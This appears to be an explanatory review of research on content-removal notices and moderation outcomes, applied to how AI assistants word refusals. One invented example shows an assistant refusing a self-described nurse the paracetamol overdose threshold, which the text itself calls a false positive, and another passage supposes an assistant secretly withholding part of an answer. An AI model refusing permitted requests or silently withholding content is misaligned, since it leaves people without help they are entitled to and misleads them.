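# What studies of content-removal notices suggest about how AI assistants should decline requests

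## What a removal notice and a refusal contain, and why the wording might matter

Content moderation is the work of deciding which user posts stay on an online platform. A platform that removes a post can leave the author uninformed, send a stock message, or explain which rule the post broke, why the rule exists and how to contest the decision. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude face a similar choice when their systems decline requests. Researchers have surveyed people whose posts were removed, followed their later posting and run experiments on the messages they received. Research on the wording of assistants' refusals is newer and more limited, so findings about removal notices could help fill the gap. That these findings apply to refusals is still a hypothesis, partly because a person whose request is declined doesn't lose finished work, as someone whose post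 is removed does.

A *moderation notice* is the message a platform sends to tell a user that it has removed or restricted their content. The *removal explanation* is the part of that message that gives a rule, a reason or both. A *refusal* is an assistant's reply that declines all or part of a request.

### How a post comes down and how an assistant declines

Researchers have done much of this work on Reddit, which consists of more than a million topic communities called subreddits. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit, write its rules and remove content that breaks them. They can also configure a program called AutoModerator to act on posts that match a pattern, such as a banned word. On Facebook and Twitter, moderators working for the company apply one set of rules to the whole site, and automated filters do part of the screening.

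When Jhaver, Appling and colleagues studied Reddit for *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), the site did not notify users when their posts were removed, and most communities chose not to either. Users could still open a removed post from their own profile page, so the only clue was its absence from the community's front page. Moderators who explained a removal left a public comment under the post, sent a private message, or attached a "flair", a tag of a few words. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between explanations from bots, from moderators' personal accounts, and from shared "modteam" accounts that represent the moderators as a group.

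With an assistant, the language model usually writes the refusal itself. Its developer has trained it to decline certain requests, and it writes the refusal as it would any other answer, so the decision and the message come together. In a *classifier block*, a separate automated filter stops the request or cuts off the answer, and the user sees whatever text the developer has prepared, if any. Some developers add a *fallback*, in which a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes this arrangement for the Claude models.

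### The parts of a notice

A complete notice would contain eight things: the fact of the decision, the rule, the offending passage, the reasoning, who decided, the consequence for the user, what the user can do next, and the appeal route, meaning any way to have someone look at the decision again. Here they are in an invented notice to a Reddit user who had posted photographs of a dispute with a landlord:

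> We have removed your post "Landlord kept my deposit, what now?" *(fact of the decision)*. It breaks Rule 4, which bars personal information *(rule)*, because the second photo shows your landlord's home address and phone number *(offending passage)*. We have this rule because readers have used such details to harass people, even when the complaint was fair *(reasoning)*. An automatic filter flagged the photo and a volunteer moderator confirmed the removal *(who decided)*. You can keep posting here, but a third removal within a month brings a one-week ban *(consequence)*. You are welcome to post this again with the address and number blacked out *(next step)*. If you think we made a mistake, you can reply to this message with your reasons, and a different moderator will look at it *(appeal route)*.

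The second invented text is an assistant's reply to a nurse. She has told it that she works on a hospital ward and asked how much paracetamol (acetaminophen), a common painkiller, counts as an overdose in an adult.

> I'm sorry, but I can't tell you how much paracetamol would be an overdose *(fact of the decision)*. Someone could use that information to hurt themselves *(reasoning)*. A doctor or pharmacist can tell you how to take it safely *(next step)*. If you are thinking about harming yourself, a crisis line can help you right now *(next step)*.

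The refusal gives the nurse three of the eight parts. She cannot tell which policy applied, or whether the word "overdose", the request for a number or doubt about her profession triggered the refusal. She does not know whether the model or a filter made the decision, whether it affects her account, or how to get it reconsidered. The advice she receives is meant for a patient. If she is a nurse, as she says, the refusal is a *false positive*, a harmless request declined by mistake, and she can find the figure in any clinical reference on the ward.

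### What the studies measure

*Understanding* is whether the user can tell what rule they broke and how. *Perceived fairness* is usually measured with a rating. Jhaver and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with the statement "I think that the removal was fair" on a five-point scale. They also asked how likely people were to post again in the same community, and they call the answer an attitude because people who intend to post again may not do so.

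The other outcomes are behaviors. *Recidivism* is a further violation by someone the platform has already moderated. The legal psychologist Tyler (2021) used it in *Social media governance* to test whether fair treatment after a takedown changes later conduct. *Disengagement* is posting less or leaving, which some authors call self-censorship. *Evasion* is getting around the rule while still doing what it forbids, for instance by using coded words or opening a new account.

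Repeat rule-breaking, or recidivism, is the outcome platforms care about most and the easiest to misread. Suppose 100 people have each had one post removed. Fifty are careful and break a rule in 1 per cent of their posts, while the other fifty are careless and break one in 7 per cent. Everyone who stays on the platform posts ten times in the following month, and nobody's habits change.

| What happens after the first removal | Posts | Repeat removals | Removals per 100 posts |
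|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 1,000 | 40 | 4 |
| Half of each group leaves | 500 | 20 | 4 |
| The careless half leaves | 500 | 5 | 1 |
| The careful half leaves | 500 | 35 | 7 |

The number of repeat removals falls when people leave, even if nobody has learned anything. Dividing removals by posts corrects for the drop in posting, but not for a change in who posts. If careless posters leave, the removal rate falls and the notice appears to have worked, whereas if careful posters leave, the rate rises and the notice appears to have made people more careless.

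Zhou and colleagues go some way towards solving this. For each user they divide later removals by the sum of those removals and the user's later posts, so that three removals in six posts weigh far more than three in 300. They then score withdrawal separately, by comparing the number of posts after the removal with the number before it. The score for self-censorship passes one half when a user's posting drops more steeply than it does for 95 per cent of users, which works out (if their logarithms are natural ones) at roughly a sixth of the earlier volume. What they call resistance is an unusually high rate of repeat removals. Compliance is whatever remains:

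P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

Someone who stops posting altogether scores close to one for self-censorship and therefore close to zero for compliance, as they should. But a user who keeps posting forbidden content and learns to dodge the filter has no removals, and so scores as compliant. Zhou and colleagues concede, when reviewing earlier work, that people who stay after an explanation may have accepted the norm or may have found a way around it.

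### Four theories of what the wording does

*Procedural justice* is the theory most often invoked in this field. Its best-known proponent, Tyler (2003), started from the police and the courts in *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and the Effective Rule of Law*. Officers can compel obedience by force or threat, he argued, but people keep to rules over time when they "buy into" the decisions. Tyler and Mentovich (2023) write in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* that fair treatment leads people to regard an authority as legitimate, meaning that they trust it and feel an obligation to obey it, and that they then follow its rules without supervision. Fair treatment has four ingredients: a chance to state one's case, neutral decision-making, respect, and an authority whose motives one can trust.

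SMGI's *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide from the Social Media Governance Initiative at Yale Law School, bases its advice about notices on these ingredients. It recommends that platforms connect the post to the particular rule instead of linking to the whole rulebook, disclose whether a person or a machine decided, and explain the rule's purpose. It also recommends including a text box in the appeal, because an "appeal" button alone gives people no voice, and having a voice is valuable even when the decision stands. The guide's main example is a parent who posts a photo of an unclothed child running through a sprinkler. According to the guide, most such parents comply gladly when told respectfully that the rule protects children from predators. This is plausible, but the parent in the example had not known the rule existed, so the example supports a second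 theory equally well.

That theory, *rule learning*, is simpler. People break rules they do not know or have misunderstood, and a notice that teaches the rule prevents the next violation, regardless of how they feel about the authority. The benefit should be largest for newcomers and people surprised by the removal, and close to nil for those who knowingly broke the rule. However, showing honest users what the limits are also helps dishonest users learn them, and SMGI reports that many platforms at first hid their rules for this reason.

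*Reactance* theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, concerns the urge to resist threats to one's freedom. According to *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), people feel reactance when something threatens a freedom they believe they have and are able to exercise. They relieve it by doing the forbidden thing, encouraging others to do it, or disparaging whoever made the threat. After the United States raised the drinking age from 18 to 21, for example, students below the new limit drank more. But when restoring the freedom looks impossible, the motive to resist fades into something like helplessness. The theory can therefore accommodate both outcomes that platforms fear, since users may defy a decision if they see a way round it and withdraw if they don't.

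The wording of a notice or refusal might matter because what researchers call controlling language, such as "must" and "should" rather than "perhaps" and "maybe", can provoke reactance, though the effect is fairly small. The meta-analysis *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found a correlation of .20 between freedom-threatening language and reactance, equivalent to about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Most of the research that Rosenberg and colleagues review concerns persuasive messages about subjects such as alcohol, vaccines or sunscreen, which readers were free to ignore. A removal has already taken the freedom away, so one standard remedy, a closing line such as "the choice is yours", would be false in a removal notice. Another remedy, offering more than one option, is more applicable here. People resisted cancer-prevention advice less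 when it offered two ways to comply, sunscreen or protective clothing, than when it offered one, and a notice or refusal can likewise list more than one thing the user may still do. Reactance may also build up through what Siegel and Rosenberg have proposed as a "reactive spiral", in which one threat makes a person more sensitive to the next. This would matter to anyone who rephrases a question and is refused again.

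According to SMGI, most platforms act on the theory of *deterrence*. They remove the post, then suspend the user, then ban them permanently. The theory holds that people weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Tyler and Mentovich, who advocate the rival view, grant that deterrence can be quite effective under the right conditions. But they object that threats work only while someone is watching, and that surveillance displaces people's willingness to behave well unprompted. Their argument also relies on governments' limited capacity to check whether people wear masks or obey speed limits. A filter can check every post, or every request to an assistant, so the case against deterrence may be weaker online.

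The four theories imply different ways to write the message. Most of the first row below comes from SMGI, while the other rows are extrapolated from theories developed for other settings.

| Theory | Specificity | Length | Tone | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice | Name the rule, apply it to this post, give its purpose | Enough room for all of that | Respect counts in its own right | Helps even if the decision stands, provided users can make their case |
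| Rule learning | Decisive | As long as the lesson takes | Matters only if it stops people reading | Helps when the answer clarifies the rule |
| Reactance | Helps where it opens up options | Short, if more text means more demands | Decisive, since commands provoke defiance | Helps by handing back some control |
| Deterrence | Spell out the penalty and the odds of detection | Short | Firm | Weakens the threat if appeals often succeed |

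A specific, courteous notice with an appeal route satisfies both of the first two rows. If users who receive one commit fewer violations afterwards, either rule learning or procedural justice could explain it. Separating the two theories takes a finer comparison, such as giving the same facts in curt and in respectful wording, or letting people argue an appeal that they then lose. Jhaver and colleagues' survey helps because it recorded whether the explanation contained anything the user did not already know. When it did not, rule learning predicts no benefit, while procedural justice still predicts some.

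### What explanations do after an unwelcome decision

Organisational psychologists studied whether explanations soften bad news long before researchers studied subreddits. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, pooled 54 independent samples from that literature, much of it about layoffs, pay cuts, hiring and denied requests. Explanations had strong effects on judgements of fairness and on three kinds of response: cooperation, retaliation (complaints, anger, theft) and withdrawal (absence, quitting, taking one's business elsewhere). They helped more when the outcome was unfavourable. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a trade-press report on the study, employees were about 43 per cent less likely to retaliate after an unpleasant decision if they received an adequate explanation.

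Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, review evidence that an explanation works only if the recipient finds it adequate and believes it sincere. Thorough detail and evident concern for the recipient each help, and their effects add up. In one experiment they describe, by Skarlicki, Folger and Gee, people who received a negative outcome with a polite message or an apology, but nothing of substance, judged it less fair and more manipulative than people who received no message at all. A refusal that consists of an apology and a "can't" is close to that condition.

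Shaw, Wild and Colquitt also found that excuses worked better than justifications. In this literature, someone giving an excuse admits that the outcome is bad but denies responsibility for it ("head office froze the budget"), while someone giving a justification accepts responsibility and defends the decision by appealing to a larger aim ("we cut the budget to save jobs"). They explain the finding with fairness theory, the idea that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened. A good excuse leaves listeners with no alternative to compare, because nothing else was possible, but they can still disagree with the aim given in a justification.

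Most removal explanations are justifications, since they defend a rule by the harm it prevents. The reply to the nurse mixes excuse and justification: "I can't" has the form of an excuse, and the sentence about self-harm then justifies the policy. It would be rash to conclude that platforms and assistants should plead inability more often, because an excuse has to be believable, and a company that wrote the policy can hardly claim that it had no choice. Shifting the blame can also make someone look weak. In a study by Bobocel and others, people who imagined that a manager had denied their request found the manager more likeable but a weaker leader if the manager pointed to someone else. The advantage of excuses also may not hold outside employment. When Conlon and Murray examined how companies answered customer complaints, customers responded better to replies that accepted responsibility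 than to replies that denied it, and someone using a platform or an assistant is closer to a customer than to an employee.

The study closest to a refusal is an early one in which Bies and Shapiro asked MBA students to recall a time when their boss had turned down a request. Students who rated the boss's explanation as more adequate also rated the boss as fairer and reported less anger. But they gave both ratings from memory, and people who have come to accept a decision may well remember the explanation as a good one. Much of the field research on employees has the same weakness. Experiments avoid this problem when the researcher decides who gets an explanation. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 samples from experiments and quasi-experiments, covering 3,481 job applicants who had no long relationship with the organisation testing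 them. Explanations raised these applicants' sense of fairness too, and did so more in real hiring than in the laboratory.

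## Surveys and interviews with people whose posts were removed

Jhaver and colleagues surveyed Reddit users within hours of a removal, to limit errors of memory. Their script picked a subreddit at random, took its newest post if that was less than 12 hours old, and repeated this until it had 10,000 posts. It waited three hours to give moderators time to act, checked which posts had been removed, and sent each affected user a private message with a link to the post and a survey invitation. They did this for a week. About 8 per cent of those contacted responded. After discarding duplicates and junk, they had 907 responses, 81 per cent of them from men and 55 per cent from people under 25.

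Forty-two per cent of respondents did not know that their post had been removed until they received the survey invitation. Nearly three-quarters had not suspected when they posted that this would happen. Sixty per cent thought the removal was unfair and 24 per cent thought it was fair. Even so, more people said they were likely to post in the same community again (43 per cent) than unlikely (34 per cent). Of the 849 people who wrote comments in the survey, 37 per cent said they did not know why their post had been removed. The true share could be higher, since others may not have known either but didn't mention it. Only 3 per cent of those who commented mentioned learning how to post successfully.

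### What went with feeling fairly treated

The table gives the main results of separate regressions, all adjusted for age, education, gender and history on Reddit. A coefficient of .38 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the feature is associated with a rise of .38 standard deviations in the rating. "None" means no statistically significant link.

| Feature | Removal seen as fair | Likely to post again |
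|---|---|---|
| Received an explanation | .38 | .09 |
| Expected the removal | .33 | .08 |
| Noticed the removal before the survey | .27 | none |
| Learned something new from the explanation (recipients only) | .20 | none |
| Found the rules clear (people who had noticed rules) | .17 | .22 |
| Read the rules before posting (same group) | −.31 | none |
| Spent longer on the post | −.12 | −.14 |

Explanations have the strongest link with fairness, but the comparison is biased in their favour. About 40 per cent of respondents said they had received one. The other 547 included most, and perhaps all, of the 379 people who learned of the removal from the survey invitation. The regression therefore largely compares people who got an explanation with people who hadn't known their post was removed until the survey reached them. Some of the benefit may come from being told about the removal at all.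 One respondent thought the removal was fine but said "it's not ok that I didn't get informed". Moderators also chose which removals to explain, and they may have explained the more defensible ones.

Among people who got an explanation, those who learned something new from it rated the removal as fairer, as rule learning predicts. Jhaver and colleagues did not compare uninformative explanations with silence, a comparison that would have tested procedural justice. They found that it made no difference whether the explanation came as a comment, a private message or a flair, or whether people thought a human or a bot had written it. They suspect that moderators and bots often send the same canned text.

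People who had read the rules were *less* likely to call the removal fair. Jhaver and colleagues state the opposite in their abstract, but their regression and discussion both report a negative link. The sample may help explain this, because it excluded people who had read the rules, followed them and kept their posts, but included rule-readers who had run into a vague rule or a moderator's mistake. One participant had lost a post for not fitting "the aesthetic of the sub" in a community devoted to a retro style called vaporwave, and disagreed with the moderators about what that style was. A mistaken removal probably upsets people most when they have tried to comply, and the same could be true of a mistaken refusal when users have explained their purpose to an assistant.

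The effort people put into a post also had a modest effect. Those who had spent longer on it resented its removal more and were less inclined to return. However, 31 per cent had spent less than a minute, roughly the time it takes to type a request to an assistant, and only 8 per cent had spent more than ten. The loss of finished work may therefore be a smaller difference between removals and refusals than it first appears.

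### The reasons people supply for themselves

When a platform gives no reason for removing a post, users tend to come up with one. Researchers call these explanations *folk theories*, informal accounts of how a system works that people use to decide how to behave. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation to learn what theories they held, and argued that platforms should treat moderation as education rather than punishment.

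Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, analysed 380 reports that users had filed with Onlinecensorship.org, an advocacy project, between 2015 and 2017. Most concerned Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. Only half of the users were confident that they understood the decision. More than half (214) explained it by attributing motives to the platform, and about a quarter (96) suspected political motives. One conservative blamed Facebook's young employees, saying their education had taught them to confuse personal offence with real offence. Another user, suspended five times for posts on subjects such as women's suicide attempts, suspected that male moderators hostile to feminists were responsible. Suzor and colleagues could not check such claims, and some may have been right.

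These theories can defeat the purpose of a sanction. A user whom Twitter had suspended over "Pizzagate", a hoax about a child-trafficking ring in a pizza restaurant, took the suspension as proof of a cover-up and was proud of having been suspended. Another user wanted to obey Facebook's rules but asked how to avoid repeating a mistake that nobody would identify. A clear notice would help the second person far more than the first. It may not help someone who already understands what the platform objected to. One man could quote the anti-gay slur he had been banned for three days for using, but still maintained that he had only expressed an opinion, since pages mocking autism stayed up.

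Jhaver and colleagues cite research in which DeVito and others found that most folk theories about social media feeds were flexible, so better information might change them. They also cite Kizilcec's finding that too much information about a system eroded trust in it.

### Stock replies, and what people want in their place

YouTube shares advertising income with many creators. If it judges a video unsuitable for advertisers, it can leave the video up but reduce or stop that income, which creators call demonetisation. For *Defaulting to boilerplate answers, they didn't engage in a genuine conversation*, Ma and Kou (2023) interviewed 28 YouTubers about this and other penalties, for an average of an hour each.

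The most concrete request from people whose posts were removed was to be shown the exact passage at fault. A creator who compiles film clips had re-edited one video "like 17 versions", each taking an hour or more to export and upload, because YouTube had not told him which scene was the problem. YouTube's copyright system does give the timestamps of a disputed segment, so that the creator can cut, mute or replace it, although one interviewee complained that it disclosed the segments one at a time and he had to start again after each. On other platforms, people often could not tell even which post was at fault, as in 108 of the 380 reports that Suzor and colleagues read. The owner of a Facebook page with many contributors offered to delete whatever had offended, but Facebook replied only that it had "a no-tolerance policy" and would not restore the page. Suzor and colleagues see no major technical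 obstacle to including a link or an extract in the notice.

People also want to know the specific rule and how it applies to them. A maker of history videos asked for a human review after YouTube restricted advertising on his film about the American slavery debate of the 1850s. The reviewer upheld the decision and selected "harmful or dangerous acts" from the advertising guidelines, but didn't explain what was dangerous in old footage. According to Ma and Kou, West had found that Facebook users were similarly irritated because replies to appeals often repeated the decision without adding anything.

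Creators also wanted a person they could ask. The film compiler, with more than 50,000 subscribers, had never managed to speak to a human reviewer and compared them to unicorns. Another creator reached YouTube's support chat, where someone repeatedly told him to check guidelines he had already read. A third, who makes videos of soothing sounds, got apologies on Twitter but no advice, much like the polite but empty messages in Skarlicki, Folger and Gee's experiment. Even when support staff restored one creator's advertising, they didn't say what had been wrong. Are (2025), in *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, interviewed people who had lost content or accounts, including activists, sex workers and sex educators, who found the automated appeals opaque and unjust. Transgender people and sex workers faced particular barriers.

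This demand for a human seems to conflict with the Reddit result, where it made no difference whether a human or a bot had explained the removal. One possible explanation comes from the creator in the support chat, who could not tell whether he was talking to a robot or to someone paid to type stock answers. People probably want a reply that deals with their case, and they expect only a human to give one. If so, users would object to a refusal when they ask a sensible follow-up question and get the same paragraph back, not merely because a machine wrote it.

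Consistency is the request that a notice can do least to meet, because wording can't make decisions consistent. One YouTuber found that a filter for mature content hid his animation but let through a second video that showed the same animation beside the original. Many Reddit users said that posts like theirs had stayed up. Suzor and colleagues suggest that platforms publish the detailed guidelines they use to train moderators, which are often much more specific than the public rules. Without these guidelines, creators share what they learn with one another. In *How advertiser-friendly is my video?*, Ma and Kou (2021) found that YouTubers shared practical knowledge about the moderation algorithms, and the history video-maker belonged to a private chat group of 40 or 50 channels that studied one another's statistics.

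### Silent restriction

In *shadowbanning*, a platform leaves a post up but stops recommending it, or hides it from most people, without telling the author. *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this harms creators' visibility, earnings and mental health, drawing on diaries and interviews with only eight creators, among them pole dancers and plus-size and LGBTQIA+ people. Larger studies had similar findings. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning*, a summary of research by Delmonaco and colleagues, describes frustration, lower engagement and a worse opinion of the platform among people who believed they had been shadowbanned. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, 2024), a survey of 627 British users, found that marginalised people often felt censored for content that broke no rule.

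All these studies start from something the user believes but cannot easily confirm, though some users try to check. One of Ma and Kou's interviewees streamed the same recording on his own channel and on friends' channels, and only the copy on his own channel lost its advertising. Another polled his fans, and 67 per cent said they had not been notified of his new video. In Suzor and colleagues' data, the owner of an organic farm shop browsed Twitter through a tool that disguises the user's location, found tweets that were missing from the normal view, and suspected political censorship. Suzor and colleagues think it more likely, if the observation was correct, that Twitter had withheld the tweets in certain countries.

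Savolainen (2022), in *The shadow banning controversy*, treats beliefs about shadowbanning as "algorithmic folklore" and describes the practice as potentially non-existent. Platforms' denials have not settled the matter. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* recounts accusations by Republican politicians against Twitter and by Black Lives Matter activists against TikTok. Platforms have a good reason to keep restrictions secret, since a spammer who learns of one can open a new account. But secrecy harms other users, because once people know that a platform restricts posts secretly, they may suspect a hidden penalty behind any technical fault or drop in audience. An assistant that secretly withheld part of an answer could similarly lead users to suspect that it was withholding something whenever it answered poorly.

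### Who answers, and what their answers can predict

Much of this evidence comes from people with a grievance. Suzor and colleagues acknowledge that people who filed a report were probably angrier than the average moderated user. Ma and Kou found some of their interviewees by searching social media for people who had posted about demonetisation. For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, one researcher shared a form with some 10,000 followers and the team collected 588 responses in two weeks. Samples like these can show what can go wrong, but not how often. Even Jhaver and colleagues, who invited people at random, got no reply from 92 per cent of them.

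The Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO), a research project led by Charles University in Prague, had Ipsos survey 12,887 members of the general public in nine EU countries in January and February 2026. It found that 9 per cent of social media users had had content removed. On average, 39 per cent of those affected appealed, and only 20 per cent of appeals succeeded (CEDMO 2026). CEDMO's *We Have European Rules, but No Protection* reports that in the Czech Republic, users did not know who had removed the content in 45 per cent of cases, and 27 per cent of appeals had an unclear outcome. The Czech percentages are rough because they are based on about 120 people, of whom some 60 appealed. Still, they suggest that the confusion is not limited to people who complain to researchers.

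Traficom's *Are you aware of your rights online?*, a survey by Finland's communications regulator, found that 44 per cent of affected consumers had received a notice with reasons, while 38 per cent had received one without. The survey counted people who felt a platform had acted against them without justification, so its sample leans towards people with a grievance.

The surveys also depend on memory. CEDMO asked about the past year, and someone who overlooked a message months ago will report that the platform sent none. This is less of a problem for the Reddit survey, but it too relied on respondents to report whether they had received an explanation.

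A sense of fairness also doesn't reliably predict what people do next. In the Reddit data, receiving an explanation accounts for roughly 15 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings but less than 1 per cent of the variation in willingness to post again. Some people who accepted their removal had no intention of changing their behaviour. Self-described trolls expected to lose their posts and enjoyed the reactions in the meantime, and one man kept posting inappropriate material in a forum for fans of the Patriots, an American football team, because he hated the team. A platform that judged its notices by fairness ratings alone would count these cases as successes. Researchers can find out whether a notice changes conduct only by linking people's answers to records of what they did, as Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues did for 10,487 people who had broken Twitter's rules, or by studying the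 records directly, as Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert did with Reddit's logs.

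## Log studies of what users do after a removal

Researchers study what users do after a removal by downloading a community's public record, finding the removals, and counting each user's later posts and removals. This shows what people did rather than what they say they will do, and it avoids the low response rates and faulty memories of surveys. But researchers can't tell whether a user read the notice, and they don't control who received one, so they have to compare users whom moderators happened to treat differently.

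### Explained and unexplained removals

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter*, used 32 million Reddit posts to compare users who received a removal explanation with users who did not. They grouped the explanations by topic and found that many taught the community's norms. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having another post removed, with no significant difference between explanations written by humans and those written by bots. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, note that the 2019 study also found that these users posted less afterwards. The lower odds of another removal may therefore partly reflect disengagement.

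A bigger difficulty is that moderators choose who gets an explanation. Suppose a moderator writes a helpful note to a newcomer who forgot to tag a good photograph, and silently deletes a spammer's posts. The newcomer will have fewer removals in the following months than the spammer, even if the newcomer never reads the note. The bias could also run the other way, if moderators save their explanations for people they are about to ban. This is the *selection problem*, and even a sample of 32 million posts doesn't solve it, because moderators' choices affect the whole sample. Communities also differ in whether they explain removals. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha had planned to include r/politics and r/technology, two of Reddit's largest communities, but found that neither gave any explanations.

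Public logs can't show whether a public comment works better than a private message, because they contain no private messages. Researchers may also count some users as having received no explanation when they received one privately. That would probably make explanations look less useful than they are.

### A comparison based on the moderators' delay

Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) partly avoided the selection problem in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*. They studied ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people state an opinion and others try to change their minds. Its 43 active moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. The moderators usually replied with the reason and instructions for appealing, and a third removal within six months brought a temporary ban. Because removals usually came with a fairly complete notice, the study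 can't separate the effect of the removal from that of the notice.

They began with a standard method, *interrupted time-series analysis*, which looks for a break in a trend. They took 2,752 removals where the user had made at least ten comments elsewhere in the community before the removal and ten after it, and fitted this equation to each outcome:

y(i) = β₀ + β₁i + β₂x(i) + β₃(i · x(i))

Here *i* is the comment's position in the sequence, and *x* is 0 before the removal and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend before the removal, β₂ is the jump at the removal, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. Almost every measure improved. Users broke fewer rules, swore less, wrote longer comments, posted more often and changed more people's minds.

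But rule-breaking had been rising before the removal. Users may have lost a comment when they were angriest, and would have calmed down anyway. To test this, Srinivasan and colleagues used moderators' delays. Moderators took more than two hours to act in about 40 per cent of cases, and some users kept commenting in the meantime.

Imagine that Ana and Ben each break a rule at noon. Moderators remove Ana's comment at 3:00 and Ben's at 3:20. Both have written something else before 3:00. Ana writes again after her removal, and Ben writes again at 3:10, while his bad comment is still up. The effect of the removal is Ana's change minus Ben's change:

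(Ana after − Ana before) − (Ben after − Ben before)

Srinivasan and colleagues compared pairs of users who had both broken a rule, one whose comment was removed before they posted again and one whose comment was removed afterward. Because both users eventually lost a comment, the moderators' choice of whom to punish cannot explain a difference between them. The study matched 775 pairs by their comments in other discussions and 1,139 by their comments in the same discussion. In both sets, the removal reduced rule-breaking in the next comment. The researchers could not attribute any other improvements to the removal. For example, users in the comparison group also wrote longer comments.

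This is the best evidence in the log studies that a removal with a notice changes how users behave, though it covers only one comment before and one after. Ana may also have had longer to cool off, because her second comment can come up to a week after her removal, while Ben's must come before his. Users who comment during the delay are unusually active and break more rules than most. The method also leaves out everyone who quit, and people who lost a comment left ChangeMyView at somewhat higher rates than other members, even after accounting for how active they had been. Srinivasan and colleagues call their study exploratory because they settled on their final hypotheses after starting work.

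### Repeated removals, and other people's

*Balancing Acts* (Shan and Qiu, 2026), a newer study that covers more communities, found that users broke fewer rules and earned more upvotes (readers' votes of approval) after moderators removed their posts. The data covered about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 communities, according to *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026), an article from Qiu's university. Shan and Qiu used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among users who had a post removed with the change among users who did not.

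The improvement was larger when users received an explanation or guidelines, when they had lost several posts, and when they had seen other people's posts removed. We would expect explanations to have this effect if users were learning the rules, but the same pattern would also appear if moderators more often gave explanations to users who were already likely to improve. The larger improvement among users who had lost several posts fits deterrence at least as well as rule learning, because each removal brings a ban closer. It also reflects who stayed, since only users who kept posting after a third removal could have a fourth. Finally, a difference-in-differences design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the removal. That is doubtful if other communities resemble ChangeMyView, where rule-breaking peaks just before moderators step in.

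Jhaver, Rathi and Saha studied how other people's removals affect users. Moderators usually pin public explanations to the top of the discussion, where anyone in it can read them. The researchers collected 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users of r/AskReddit and r/science, and found 636 explanations moderators had posted in June 2022. They defined bystanders as everyone who had commented in those discussions except the author of the removed post. They matched nearly 5,000 bystanders in each community with a much larger group who had posted there but had not commented in any discussion with an explanation.

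Over the next six months, the bystanders posted more than the comparison group and devoted a larger share of their posts to replies, by about 20 percentage points in both communities. The bystanders' removal rate did not change in either community. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha suggest that an explanation shows bystanders that someone is looking after the community, and they recommend that communities put resources into public explanations partly for this reason.

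The increase in posting is less convincing than it looks because the researchers selected the two groups differently. The bystanders had all commented in June, whereas the comparison users only had to have posted in the previous six months. The researchers started counting each comparison user's posts from an arbitrary date in June, and some of these users had probably lost interest by then. People who are active when the count starts will post more in the following months than people who may already have left, whether or not they have read a removal explanation. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha also acknowledge that some bystanders may have left the discussion before the explanation appeared. They had hoped to compare human and automated explanations, but every explanation in r/AskReddit came from a bot and every one in r/science came from a human.

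Any effect of removal notices on bystanders has little bearing on assistants, because a refusal usually appears in a private conversation, where only the person who receives it can learn from it.

### Bots, team accounts and personal accounts

The largest of these studies, by Zhou and colleagues, covers 11,795,036 removal explanations addressed to 9.3 million Reddit users between January 2021 and December 2025. They found the explanations by searching moderators' public comments for removal language and a username. The study therefore compares kinds of notice with one another and has no comparison group of users who received none. Zhou and colleagues classified senders by account name, counting names containing "bot" or "auto" as bots, names containing "modteam" as shared team accounts, and the rest as personal accounts. Bots sent 86 per cent of the explanations.

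Their scores for self-censorship, resistance and compliance run from 0 to 1, and an example shows what they measure. Take a user with ten posts in the period before a removal, three in the period after it, and one further removal. The score for self-censorship starts from the logarithm of the change in posting, where the removed post counts as an eleventh earlier post:

x = ln(3 ÷ 11) = −1.30

P(self-censorship) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.443 × (−1.30 + 1.846))) ≈ 0.31

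For resistance, the rate of further removals is 1 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.25:

P(resistance) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−20 × (0.25 − 0.5))) ≈ 0.007

P(compliance) = (1 − 0.31) × (1 − 0.007) ≈ 0.68

Zhou and colleagues print a slope of 0.2 in their formula for resistance, but 0.2 must be a misprint for 20. Their text gives 20, and only 20 reproduces their reported median score of 0.000045. A slope of 0.2 would give nearly everyone a score close to one half.

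The same formulas give these scores for other users:

| Posts before | Posts after | Further removals | Self-censorship | Resistance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.00005 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.007 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.00005 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.00005 | 0.93 |

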